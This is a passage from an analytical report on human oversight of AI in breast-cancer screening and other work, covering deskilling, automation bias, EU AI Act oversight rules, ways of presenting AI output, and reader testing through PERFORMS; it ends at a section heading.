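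Usage data can measure results on a larger scale, but not learning. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool. People with more expertise in a task's subject succeeded more often, yet on coding tasks people in other occupations did almost as well as software engineers. This suggests that knowing what the code should do can matter more than being a professional programmer. But the analysis counted a session as successful if, for example, the code passed its tests, and such code can still contain a fault that a skilled reviewer would have caught.

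### What would count as evidence about a trained cohort

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes the general measurement problem. Experiments can measure learning, but only in small groups over short periods. Usage data cover huge numbers of people over long periods, but record only what people produce with AI, not what they could do without it.

To show that people who train with AI oversee it less well, researchers would have to follow two similar groups of trainees, one with AI and one without, through months or years of real work. Assigning hospitals or training programmes to the two groups at random would be best. Comparing this year's residents with those of ten years ago would be much weaker, because workloads, teaching and the people entering the profession have also changed.

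Both groups would then read the same mammograms with the AI off and with it on. If the AI-trained group did worse with it off, that would be evidence of never-skilling. If the groups did equally well with it off but the AI-trained group caught fewer of the AI's errors with it on, that group would have a stronger automation bias. The AI-trained group might also read less well unaided but catch just as many of the AI's errors, because they know its weaknesses. Their training would then have left them less skilled at reading mammograms but no worse at oversight.

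The test would need to include many cancers that the AI misses, because two groups with the same overall sensitivity could differ greatly in how many of those cancers they catch, as in the earlier example of specialists and general radiologists.

For programmers, the equivalent would be to plant faults in AI-written code, including some that its automatic tests do not detect, and count how many each group finds. Someone would also have to supervise the participants while they work without AI, because in Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 per cent of those who were supposed to work without it used it anyway. About 25 per cent still did in the second pilot, after stricter warnings.

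The number of trainees needed is manageable. Suppose that residents trained without AI catch half of the cancers AI misses, and those trained with it catch 40 per cent. If each resident read 20 such cancers, and residents' true rates typically differed from their group's average by ten percentage points, about 35 residents in each group, or 70 in total, would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The thyroid trial had 52. It would be harder to keep AI away from half of the residents for long enough to affect their skills, in hospitals where their colleagues use it every day.

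## Whether oversight needs people who could do the work alone

"Oversight" can mean checking each case, auditing results over many cases, taking over when the system fails, or deciding what the right answer was. These jobs require different amounts of unaided skill, and different numbers of people who have it. Losing some of that skill would do little harm where overseers don't need it.

### Four jobs called oversight

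A reader who checks each case needs the unaided skill to find the cancers that the AI missed. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes such checks in Germany, where radiologists could choose to use software that tagged the least suspicious examinations as normal. In the group read with the software, it tagged 154,891 examinations. Radiologists sent 8,032 of them to a consensus conference anyway, recalled 1,905 of the women and found 20 cancers.

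Dismissing a false alarm also takes skill, but the amount of skill depends on what the AI has marked. In the experiment by Sossavi and colleagues, second readers corrected 63 per cent of the AI's false marks on benign macrocalcifications (coarse calcium deposits) but only 21 per cent of those on benign masses.

An audit compares the AI's decisions with what later happened to the women. Most of this is record-keeping and statistics, but it still needs some expert readers. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested a Google system on past mammograms from two London centres, with 39 months of follow-up. The AI recalled 27 per cent of the women who later had an interval cancer. The figure fell to 16 per cent when the researchers counted only recalls in which the AI had also marked the cancer itself. An audit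 that counted all recalls would have credited the AI with cancers it had not located. Checking the AI's marks takes someone who can find the cancer on the image.

Taking over from the AI requires enough people with full unaided skill. The London system could not read 8.7 per cent of examinations, such as those of women with breast implants, so two people would have to read these even when the AI was working. For the rest, the researchers estimated that using the AI as second reader would cut reading time by 36 per cent at one centre and 44 per cent at the other. If a programme reduced its staff to match and the AI then failed, it would have only about 60 per cent of the readers it needed, however skilled they were. Reading mammograms, unlike flying an aircraft, can wait a few days while the system is repaired, so the shortage matters mainly if the AI is out of use for weeks.

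Deciding what the right answer was takes the most skill but the fewest people. A biopsy can show that a woman has cancer, but not whether the cancer was visible on her last mammogram. In the London study, experts who took no part in the reading marked the site of the cancer for 94.5 per cent of the women with cancer, and the researchers scored the AI's marks against theirs. In the Swiss study *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, radiologists classed 31 per cent of interval cancers as potentially missed, but the researchers noted that this share depends heavily on whether reviewers know that the woman developed cancer.

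### What EU law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, these include most medical AI, because medical device rules already require an outside body to assess most of it.

The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires suppliers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on the output. The Commission's *Article 26* page sets out a separate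 duty for hospitals and other users to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority".

Neither provision sets a level of unaided skill. A reader can know about automation bias and still miss a cancer because the AI left it unmarked. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* also describes how responsibility for reducing the bias is split unevenly between suppliers and users. The Act requires two people to confirm a result separately only when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. It has no equivalent rule for medical AI, so double reading remains a choice for screening programmes.

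These requirements do not yet apply to medical devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment adopted in July 2026, postponed them by a year to 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly. However, suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes. That may be the relevant deadline for software already in use in public screening programmes.

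The rules could change again before 2028. A proposal to simplify medical device law would exempt the devices from the Act's high-risk requirements unless the Commission specifically applied some of them, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026) reported that the European Parliament was due to vote on the simplification in December 2026.

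### Overruling a more accurate AI

Preserving people's skill to overrule an AI may seem pointless, or even harmful, if the AI is more accurate than they are. In a study of 115,973 British examinations, Google's system found 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, while the first human reader found 7.54, according to Imperial College London's *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists*.

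Experiments in many fields support this objection. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled over 100 of them and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. In the breakdown given by *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the combination beat people by 0.46 standard deviations where people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI was better.

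Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*. They found that people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI, by 0.35. The 0.35 gap is probably somewhat too large. Picking the higher of two scores after an experiment tends to pick a lucky one, so the combination would look slightly worse even if it were equally good.

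Radiologists have the same difficulty using an AI more accurate than they are. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments (2025)*, the AI alone scored 0.824 on a measure of accuracy that weights sensitivity and specificity equally. Eleven radiologists scored 0.698 alone and 0.743 with the AI. When the researchers gave the radiologists' opinions to the AI, it scored 0.841. This may mean the radiologists knew something useful that the AI did not, though the 0.017 gain is well within the margin of error. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI (2026)* reports that the accuracy of 227 radiologists rose only from 90.1 to 90.6 per cent with AI, and that the more accurate ones tended to gain less.

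In the German programme, the AI corrected the radiologists much more often than they corrected it. The software showed an alert when a radiologist judged an examination normal that it had rated highly suspicious. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of these alerts and rejected 1,156, and the accepted alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. A second reader might have caught some of those cancers anyway. Radiologists found 20 cancers among examinations the software had tagged as normal. Eisemann and colleagues modelled what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal. The AI group's advantage in cancer detection would have shrunk only from 17.6 to 16.7 per cent, and its recall rate would have been 15 per cent below the control group's instead of 2.5 per cent.

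Radiologists might have found more than 20 cancers if they had not seen the tags. The researchers also ran the AI on the control group's examinations without showing anyone the results. It would have tagged 107,164 of them as normal, and radiologists found 25 cancers among these, or 0.23 per 1,000. When the tags were available, the rate was 0.13 per 1,000, about 45 per cent lower, the same difference as in the Nottingham experiment.

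This looks like automation bias in ordinary practice, but the result is close to what chance could produce, and radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the software. They also recalled slightly more of the women with normal examinations in the AI group than in the other group (12 per 1,000, compared with 11), which is hard to explain if they were simply deferring to the tags.

Human overrides did more good in the London study. Pairs of readers arbitrated the disputed cases, and at one centre they arbitrated every recall. They overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 recalls of women without cancer, but also 93 recalls of women who had cancer or developed it during follow-up. Letting all 2,400 overruled recalls stand would have meant recalling about 25 women without cancer for each woman with it. Some of the 93 recalls might still not have led to a diagnosis, because the AI had marked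 the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases where experts had located the cancer.

The overrides also dismissed some cancers. Either the AI or the first reader had flagged 32 per cent of the interval cancers before arbitration, but only 9 per cent were still recalled afterwards. Warren and colleagues suggest that readers may have dismissed some of these because they saw no change from an earlier mammogram, which the AI did not analyse. A skilled reader can therefore clear false alarms, but can also undo the AI's advantage in detecting early cancers.

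The objection is strongest for examinations that a well-tested AI rates as very low risk. But results from a working AI do not show how useful human readers would be if it stopped working well. Only 0.9 per cent of the London system's training images came from Siemens machines, which make up about 16 per cent of the machines in the English programme. On Siemens images, reading with the AI was 5.7 percentage points less sensitive than ordinary double reading, though that estimate comes from only 35 cancers.

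### Audits instead of case checking

Perhaps a programme could do without expert checks on each case if it counted interval cancers and withdrew the AI when they rose. This would catch a large failure, but slowly. Even if readers' avoidable misses doubled, the English interval cancer rate would rise only from 3.0 to about 3.2 per 1,000, as described earlier. Auditors would need about 1.2 million women screened before the change and as many after it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that rise. England screens that many in seven months, but would then have to wait up to three years for the interval cancers to appear. A centre that screened 25,000 women a year would need nearly 50 years to screen that many.

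Records can also be incomplete. At both London centres, the screening database contained fewer interval cancers than expected from national figures, and Warren and colleagues had to add cases from other years to make up the shortfall.

Readers who check each case can give a much faster warning. Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women a year and its AI tags 59,000 examinations as normal. At the German rate, readers would find about eight cancers a year among them. Then suppose a faulty update makes the AI tag another 60 cancers a year as normal. If readers catch half of these, the count rises from eight to 38 a year, which the programme could notice within months. If their skill or attention has declined so much that they catch only five, the count rises to 13, an increase the programme could easily mistake for chance variation.

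A programme could get this warning without having experts read everything if it regularly tested the AI on a separate set of cases, as Paola Clauser recommended. It would still need a small group of skilled readers to establish the right answers for those cases.

### Skills that surgeons no longer need

People also give up skills for good reasons. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen and make repairs if something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, surgeons can handle many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

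This is one surgeon's recollection, but it is a reasonable argument against preserving every old skill. The old fallback became less important because surgeons gained another way to deal with complications. Until then, Chehade's worry was justified.

The comparison with screening is weaker because surgeons often learn of a complication during the operation or soon afterwards. When an AI misses a cancer, the woman goes home without anyone knowing about the mistake. Readers could safely lose the ability to find such cancers only if something else found them, such as a different kind of scan or a second AI that made different mistakes.

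In *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (2026), the radiologist Kay Wu also accepts that some skills lapse, noting that computed tomography (CT) and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) made some of the skills for reading conventional X-rays less important. But CT and MRI gave radiologists more to interpret, whereas AI does some of the interpreting. Wu argues that people cannot safely delegate a task unless they understand it well enough to see when the machine is wrong.

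Overseeing an AI does not always require being able to do the whole task. A radiographer with no training in reading mammograms could notice that the AI had analysed the wrong woman's images or produced no result. But recognising a cancer that the AI failed to mark takes nearly the same skill as reading mammograms without AI.

### A checker who makes the same mistakes

Unaided skill is not enough, because a checker is useful only if they catch errors the machine makes. Suppose an AI finds 90 of 100 cancers, and the programme recalls a woman if either the AI or the checker flags her. The table compares three hypothetical checkers.

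| Checker | Finds alone, out of 100 | Finds of the 10 the AI missed | Found by AI and checker together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled, with errors unrelated to the AI's | 80 | 8 | 98 |
| Equally skilled, but misses every cancer the AI misses | 80 | 0 | 90 |
| Less skilled, with errors unrelated to the AI's | 60 | 6 | 96 |

The second checker reads mammograms much better than the third but adds nothing to the AI. Testing each person alone on an ordinary set of cases would rank the second checker above the third, even though the third is better at checking the AI.

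Real readers fall somewhere between these extremes. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* describes 13 cancers that an AI failed to locate. The median error rate of human readers on those cancers was 63 per cent, so a typical checker would have found about four in ten. Some cancers are hard for humans and AI alike, so their errors overlap. Seeing the AI's output can increase that overlap, as it did in Nottingham.

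Errors that experts share with the AI can also distort the audit. Suppose an AI misses ten detectable cancers, but the experts reviewing them have come to regard eight as undetectable after years of working with similar software. The audit would report two avoidable misses instead of ten. If developers used the same experts' judgements to train the next version, it could learn to overlook the same cancers. No study of screening appears to have measured whether this happens, but the possibility is a reason to have some reviewers judge images without seeing the AI's opinion.

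### Work with no later diagnosis

Screening suits oversight unusually well, because readers answer one narrow question and many of their errors are eventually discovered. Other medical work gives less reliable feedback. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology (2026)* followed radiologists who used AI to look for blood clots in the lungs. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI had not, both found no clot on 54 per cent of follow-up scans. The radiologist may have been wrong the first time, or the clot may have dissolved with treatment.

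AI that works for hours or days on an open-ended task may produce errors that no later event reveals. For example, AI agents did nearly all the work of reviewing the research in the *AutoAnalysis* project. They screened 15,495 records, selected 2,403 papers to read in full, included 420 and extracted the results. The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each of three stages. They called this a sanity check and said larger independent audits were needed.

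Even if a sample of 30 contained no errors, the true error rate could be almost 10 per cent, which would mean nearly 1,500 wrong decisions at the screening stage. Unlike a missed cancer, which eventually comes to light by itself, these errors would be found only if someone repeated part of the work. That person would need to know how to judge whether a study belonged in the review.

The researchers also had a second AI, from a different model family, check random samples at each stage, and it agreed closely with the first. But Vaccaro and colleagues warn that models from different families may still make similar errors, so their agreement does not prove that the work is right. Like the second checker in the table, the second AI adds little if it makes the same errors as the first.

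This kind of work also takes longer to check. The German radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on an examination tagged as normal, so they could look at every one. An overseer who repeated a week of an AI's work would save no time by using it, so people will instead check a sample, a summary or the steps that seem most doubtful. Choosing those steps takes expertise too. Anthropic's engineers had this kind of problem in mind when they worried about losing the skills needed to supervise Claude.

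Some long tasks have parts that are easy to check. Someone without expertise can run a program's tests or look up whether a cited study exists. Deciding whether the tests cover the right things, or whether the study supports the conclusion, takes knowledge of the subject. An organisation could therefore manage with fewer experts if it gave them only the questions that need that knowledge.

The mammography losses measured in Nottingham do not predict how many faults a programmer or scientist will overlook in an AI's report, but they are a reason to test overseers on errors planted by researchers, with and without the AI's conclusions in view. For open-ended work, planted errors may be the only ones whose right answers are known in advance, and designing them takes people who understand the work.

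## Changing when and how the AI gives its opinion

Programmes can try to reduce automation bias by changing when readers see the AI's output, or how much of it they see. These remedies are not designed to address a lasting loss of skill, although some also give readers unaided practice. A remedy succeeds here if it helps readers catch the cancers that the software misses, which means bringing *h*₀ closer to *u*. Many experiments report only overall accuracy, which can rise while *h*₀ falls.

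### Reading first, then looking at the prompts

According to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, the Food and Drug Administration requires radiologists to read the mammogram before looking at the CAD prompts and does not allow them to disregard a finding because CAD did not mark it. If readers followed both rules and searched just as carefully, they would find as many unmarked cancers as they would without the software. But CAD could then only add recalls, because readers could not treat the absence of a mark as a reason not to recall a healthy woman.

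Reading a scan first without the AI's marks and then again with them takes more time. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, which pools studies of lung scans, found that radiologists took about 78 seconds longer per scan than without AI when the marks came after a first reading, and 11 seconds less when the marks appeared from the start. Neither change was statistically significant. A European guide, *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, reports that showing the marks from the start is quicker and only minimally less accurate. Busy radiologists therefore have a reason to skip the first reading, as Joshua Fenton suspected some CAD users did.

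Readers who do take the first look may search less carefully because they know that prompts will follow. *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?* (Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues, 2019) tested this with non-experts. According to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022), participants looked at less of the image on the first look when prompts would follow than when they would not.

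Kunar compared the two orders using 20 students with no training in reading mammograms. Each student judged 1,000 images with prompts shown from the start and 1,000 with prompts shown after a first answer. In each set, 100 images contained a cancer that Kunar had pasted in. The prompts correctly marked 60 of these cancers, marked the wrong place for 20 and left 20 unmarked.

Students missed 21 per cent of the cancers when they answered first and 29 per cent when they saw the prompts from the start, with no significant difference in false alarms. The benefit was clear for cancers with a prompt in the wrong place but not significant for unmarked cancers. However, students missed more of the correctly marked cancers when they answered first, 11 per cent instead of 6 per cent. Kunar suggests that they were readier to dismiss a prompt if it contradicted an answer they had already given.

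That drawback would matter more with better software. If an AI marks 90 of every 100 cancers, missing an extra 5 per cent of those means 4.5 more missed cancers. To make up for this, readers would have to find 4.5 more of the other ten, a 45-point improvement. Kunar's overall figures imply an improvement of roughly 15 to 28 points on the cancers without a correct prompt, depending on how the averages were weighted. At that rate, reading first would find more cancers overall only if the software marked fewer than about 75 to 85 per cent of them. The readers were students, so the exact figures may not apply to radiologists, but they are a reason to doubt Kunar's advice that reading first should be the default in every clinic.

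Reading the mammogram before seeing the AI's advice did not prevent automation bias among the six radiologists in Filippo Pesapane's experiment in Milan. When they saw the advice first, they followed the secretly altered ratings in 36 per cent of readings. When they read the mammogram first, they still changed to the wrong advice in 61 of 180 readings (34 per cent), according to AuntMinnieEurope. Reading first may have helped even less than these figures suggest, because the first rate may include errors the radiologists would have made anyway, while the second counts only changes of mind. The altered ratings were off by one category, which is different from an unmarked cancer.

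Pesapane's team also tried showing heatmaps of the areas that had most influenced the AI. The radiologists then followed wrong advice in only about 17 or 18 per cent of readings, whichever order they used. But the sessions with heatmaps always came last, when the radiologists saw the same mammograms for the third time. The researchers had also made the advice wrong by altering only the ratings, so the heatmaps may still have highlighted the cancer and exposed the error. A heatmap is unlikely to highlight a cancer that the AI has actually missed.

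### Marks only where the reader asks

Nico Karssemeijer's group in the Netherlands designed a system in which CAD marks stay hidden until the reader clicks on a suspicious area. If the software has marked that area, an outline and a score appear. The system is meant to help readers interpret what they have already noticed without distracting them with false prompts elsewhere, but it cannot draw their attention to a cancer they have overlooked.

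The group's first experiment, *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support*, tested the system on 120 cases, including 40 cancers that the original readers had missed. Four screening radiologists and five other trained readers judged every case with and without CAD. The researchers also combined each reader's scores with CAD's scores for the same areas by computer. The table shows the share of cancers that readers located correctly, averaged over false-alarm rates of up to 10 per cent.

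| Readers | Unaided | With marks on request | Scores combined by computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 radiologists | 24.9% | 29.3% | 32.7% |
| 5 other readers | 25.2% | 39.2% | 33.0% |
| All nine | 25.1% | 34.8% | 32.9% |

The overall gain was statistically significant, and reading time hardly changed. Most of the gain came from the readers who were not radiologists, and one of the four radiologists did worse. The radiologists would have done slightly better if the computer had combined the scores for them, though with four people this could easily be due to chance.

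*Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography* (Hupse, Samulski and colleagues, 2013) then compared marks on request with ordinary prompts. Nine screening radiologists and three residents read 200 cases twice, once in each mode. Eighty were cancers, 17 of which had been missed at screening. On a measure of how many cancers readers locate at low false-alarm rates, they scored 0.57 unaided and 0.62 with marks on request. Ordinary prompts made no difference to the score.

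Hiding the marks may not explain the whole gain. The unaided result came from first looks in the sessions with prompts, when readers may have searched less carefully. AuntMinnieEurope's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts* also notes that the marks shown on request came with scores and the ordinary prompts did not. The scores could have helped readers even if every mark had been visible from the start.

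Neither of these results shows what happened when the software was wrong. In the first experiment, CAD missed seven of the 40 cancers, but the main results combine these with the cancers it marked. Hupse and colleagues' main results do the same. This is a serious gap, because a reader who clicks on a doubtful area and sees no mark is reassured about that area.

*Suspicious minds* (Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman, 2020) found signs of such reassurance. About 40 non-experts searched artificial images for clusters of calcifications, and four of the 40 clusters had no mark. The typical participant clicked on about 108 places where no mark appeared, and then reported a cluster in only about 1 per cent of them. They were usually right not to report one, since most of those places contained no cluster. Marks on request did not improve detection (65.7 per cent, compared with 67.3 per cent unaided),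 but this result too combines marked and unmarked clusters.

Another experiment by Kunar, the only one of these to test the software's errors separately, let students choose whether to see the prompts after giving a first answer. They did so only about a third of the time. They missed more cancers overall than with prompts from the start (32 per cent, compared with 26), but had fewer false alarms (17 per cent, compared with 30). When the software left the cancer unmarked or put the prompt in the wrong place, misses did not differ significantly, so the experiment found no clear benefit in those cases.

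### Lower thresholds

Lowering the score at which a prompt appears leaves fewer cancers unmarked, but it means more false prompts, more reading and probably more recalls.

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes GEMINI, a screening study that gives an idea of the size of this drawback. The AI selected examinations for extra review by senior readers. The researchers used a low threshold and calculated the effect of a higher one.

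| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Extra reviews | 896 | 1,345 |
| Women recalled | 45 | 55 |
| Extra cancers found | 10 | 11 |

At the higher threshold, readers did about 90 reviews for each extra cancer they found. Lowering the threshold added 449 reviews and ten recalls but found only one more cancer. About nine in ten reviews took no longer than an ordinary reading (59 seconds), so the additional reviews probably took seven or eight hours. Some programmes would accept the extra work and recalls to find one more cancer, but one case is too few to show how many more a lower threshold would usually find.

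Where readers see the prompts themselves, the extra time may be small. In the Nottingham experiment, cases with four or more prompts took nine seconds longer than cases with none. If a lower threshold moved 1,000 of a reader's 5,000 yearly mammograms from no prompts to four or more, that would add two and a half hours of reading a year. Losing trust in the prompts could be a bigger problem. Radiologists in Freer and Ulissey's study of CAD already rejected 97.4 per cent of the marks, according to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*.

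A prompt also helps only if the reader acts on it. In the invented example used earlier, software marks 90 of 100 cancers, and readers recall 85 per cent of those and 60 per cent of the other ten, or 82.5 in all. If a lower threshold marks five more cancers and readers recall 85 per cent of these too, the total rises to 83.75. But the new prompts will have low scores, which readers may take to mean the area is harmless. If readers still recall only 60 per cent of these five, the total stays at 82.5.

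Readers would also find a missing prompt more reassuring. If they therefore recalled only 35 per cent of the five cancers that remain unmarked, the gain from the first case would disappear. GEMINI could not test this, because its result concerns cancers the AI had flagged. A proper test would compare how readers treat the remaining unmarked cancers at two thresholds.

### Leaving out the reassurance

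An AI could alert readers to suspicious mammograms without telling them that the others look normal. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) tested this in four experiments with 152 students. The software showed a message beside each image it suspected of cancer, rather than marking the image itself. Some groups saw only these messages, while others also saw "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely" for the remaining images. Each student judged 300 mammograms, including 30 with cancer, and the software failed to flag ten of those 30.

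Students missed fewer cancers when the software showed only alerts and worded them firmly ("Cancer Present" instead of "Cancer Likely"). They still relied too much on the messages. This is unsurprising, because a missing alert contains the same information as a message that cancer is absent. In the experiments, 18 per cent of images with an alert contained a cancer, compared with 5 per cent of images without an alert. Anyone who learned this pattern could take a missing alert as reassurance.

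Scores for the whole image can also change how people search. In a second experiment, Du-Crow and colleagues added a score from 1 to 10 to each image. People spent more time on images with high scores and less on those with low scores. They made over a third more false alarms on images scoring above seven, but did not find significantly more clusters. Jessie Gommers, who led the Dutch eye-tracking experiment, told RSNA that low scores probably reassured radiologists and helped them move faster through normal cases. Hiding low scores would therefore lose some of the time AI saves.

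The German screening software combined "normal" tags with alerts that appeared after a radiologist had judged a suspicious examination normal. A programme could keep the alerts and hide the tags, so that radiologists would make their first judgement without the AI's reassurance. They would still know that an alert might follow, which could make them less careful. The German study did not compare alerts alone with alerts and tags together.

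Another possibility is to show AI output only when it is likely to help. Gommers' team is developing ways to predict when the AI is uncertain, and is studying whether readers should see its output immediately or on request. Hiding uncertain output could prevent some errors, but not those in which the AI confidently classifies a woman with cancer as healthy.

### Independent readings and a rule for disagreements

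Automation bias cannot affect a reader who never sees the AI's output. ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 55,581 women, used an AI as an independent third reader. According to AuntMinnie, the AI flagged 246 of the 269 cancers the programme found, so only the radiologists flagged the other 23.

| Who reads | Cancers found | Of the 23 the AI missed |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 246 | 0 |
| Two radiologists | 250 | 23 |
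| One radiologist and the AI | 261 | 15 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 269 | 23 |

This tests radiologists on cancers that an AI actually missed, although it leaves out any that the radiologists and the AI all missed. One radiologist and the AI together would have found 11 more cancers than two radiologists did, but that radiologist would have caught only 15 of the 23 cancers that the AI missed. Independent reading prevents automation bias, but it does not make up for losing the second radiologist.

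It also prevents the AI from guiding the reader's search, so if only the AI flags a cancer, its detection depends on the people who settle disagreements. In *ESR Essentials*, the European Society of Breast Imaging accepts that AI could at least partly replace one of two readers but says the best way to use it is unknown.

Much of the protection could be lost if the arbitrators who settle disagreements see the AI's answer. Suppose one radiologist flags the 15 cancers that the AI missed, and the arbitrators can see that the AI rated those women as healthy. If they therefore dismissed 45 per cent of these cancers, matching the relative fall in the Nottingham experiment, they would lose about seven. The total would fall from 261 to 254, removing most of the advantage over two radiologists. Arbitrators may be more or less easily swayed than the Nottingham readers, who were searching for cancers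 rather than settling disagreements.

Arbitrators may also be too sceptical of the AI. In GEMINI, they dismissed over half of the AI-referred examinations after comparing them with earlier mammograms. The researchers took this as a sign that senior readers could critically assess the AI and quickly overrule it. But a quick dismissal can miss a cancer, and arbitrators in the London study did dismiss some cancers.

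Showing arbitrators every flagged area, without saying whether a person or the AI flagged it, could reduce both problems. They would know where to look but could not favour or distrust a mark because it came from the AI. To test this, researchers could give the same disputed cases to two groups of arbitrators, tell only one group the source of each mark, and count the cancers each group dismisses, separately for each source. No such comparison in breast screening seems to have been published.

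### Making people commit to an answer

Software can enforce a first reading by hiding the AI's output until the person records an answer. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca's team at Harvard University, 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to answer before seeing its suggestion, some had to wait for it and others had to ask for it. Taken together, people accepted wrong suggestions less often with these designs than when they were shown a suggestion and an explanation straight away. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this overreliance most.

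This study tested people on the AI's errors, but the task was very different from searching for a rare cancer. People choosing an ingredient can see all the options, while a reader has to search for the cancer and can record an answer without having looked carefully. Kunar's students also had to record an answer first, and this did not significantly help them with unmarked cancers.

Recording a first answer also doesn't stop people from changing it for poor reasons. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents gave a first rating, saw the AI's output and could then revise. When they changed only how confident they were, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their own judgement. A stricter rule would send a woman to arbitration whenever the first reader had flagged her before seeing the AI's output,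 even if the reader then changed their mind. That would stop readers from dismissing cancers they had already found, but would also send more healthy women to arbitration.

### Warnings and training

Telling people that an AI makes mistakes is easy, but mild warnings seem to do little. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) reports three experiments with 40 participants each. In one, students read either that the computer's prompts help people find cancers or that they can cause people to miss them, and the two groups made similar errors. In the next, one group read that the prompts were accurate and should be used, while the other read that they were often wrong and should be ignored.

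When half the images contained a cancer, the strong warning reduced misses if the prompt was in the wrong place, but did not significantly reduce misses of unmarked cancers. When only one image in ten contained a cancer, which is closer to screening, the warning reduced false alarms but had no significant effect on misses of any kind. Students told to ignore the prompts still benefited from correct ones, so they were evidently using them.

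The experiments also lacked a group that received neither message, so some of the difference may have come from praise making one group rely more on the prompts, and not from the warning making the other group rely less. Kunar and Watson point out that companies usually advertise the benefits of their software, so the effect of praise may matter in clinics too.

Professionals may not do much better. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research in which clinicians followed wrong advice about chest X-rays even after being told that the system was unreliable. The second readers in the experiment by Sossavi and colleagues had read about their AI's common failures, yet caught fewer than half of the missed cancers. The experiment had no group without this information, so its effect is unknown. Making overseers aware of automation bias, as the EU's AI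 Act requires, is therefore unlikely to be enough.

Training on specific failures is more promising than a general warning, because it could teach readers which cancers a particular AI tends to miss. Pesapane's team recommends teaching common failures and discussing cases where people and the AI disagreed. Gommers also wants radiologists to learn to interpret AI output critically and to feel accountable for their decisions. These experiments don't directly support either proposal, and *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, a 2026 review of the same problem, describes direct evidence from breast imaging as limited.

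A trial could randomly assign readers to training on an AI's known misses or to an equally long course on mammography in general. Both groups would then use the AI to read new cases, including many cancers it had missed. The researchers would need to count false alarms, because readers who simply recalled more patients would catch more of the AI's misses without having learned when to distrust it.

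## Keeping unaided skill in practice and measuring it

Readers need practice without the AI to avoid losing their skill. Changing how the AI presents its output cannot bring back a skill they have lost. A programme can tell whether the practice is enough only by testing readers with the AI off. British breast screening already has a suitable test, although it was designed for general quality control.

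### The PERFORMS test sets

The University of Nottingham runs Personal Performance in Mammographic Screening (PERFORMS), which has tested British readers for more than 30 years. Twice a year it offers a set of 60 difficult past cases, including biopsy-proven cancers and normal mammograms from women whose next mammogram was also normal. Readers record their decisions online, then receive feedback on each case and a comparison with other readers. The NHS requires all its screening readers to take part, according to AuntMinnie, though *Implementing remote image reading in the NHS Breast Screening Programme* also allows an equivalent scheme.

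The sets do detect differences in skill. *How new readers perform as compared to more experienced readers* (Chen, 2016) compared 59 newcomers with 726 experienced readers on the same cases. The newcomers recalled 73 per cent of the cancers and the experienced readers 86 per cent. According to the reported figures, the newcomers' specificity was slightly higher (85.9 per cent, compared with 83.6), although Chen describes it as lower. Some of the gap in sensitivity may therefore reflect newcomers' general reluctance to recall cases.

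A set can also be used for training. In October 2021 the scheme offered an optional set about features that do not need a recall. In *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening*, Chen, James and colleagues (2023) reported that the 317 readers who took the ordinary rounds before and after this set had a significantly lower recall rate in the later round. But the two rounds used different cases, and there was no comparison group.

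### Tracking skill as AI arrives

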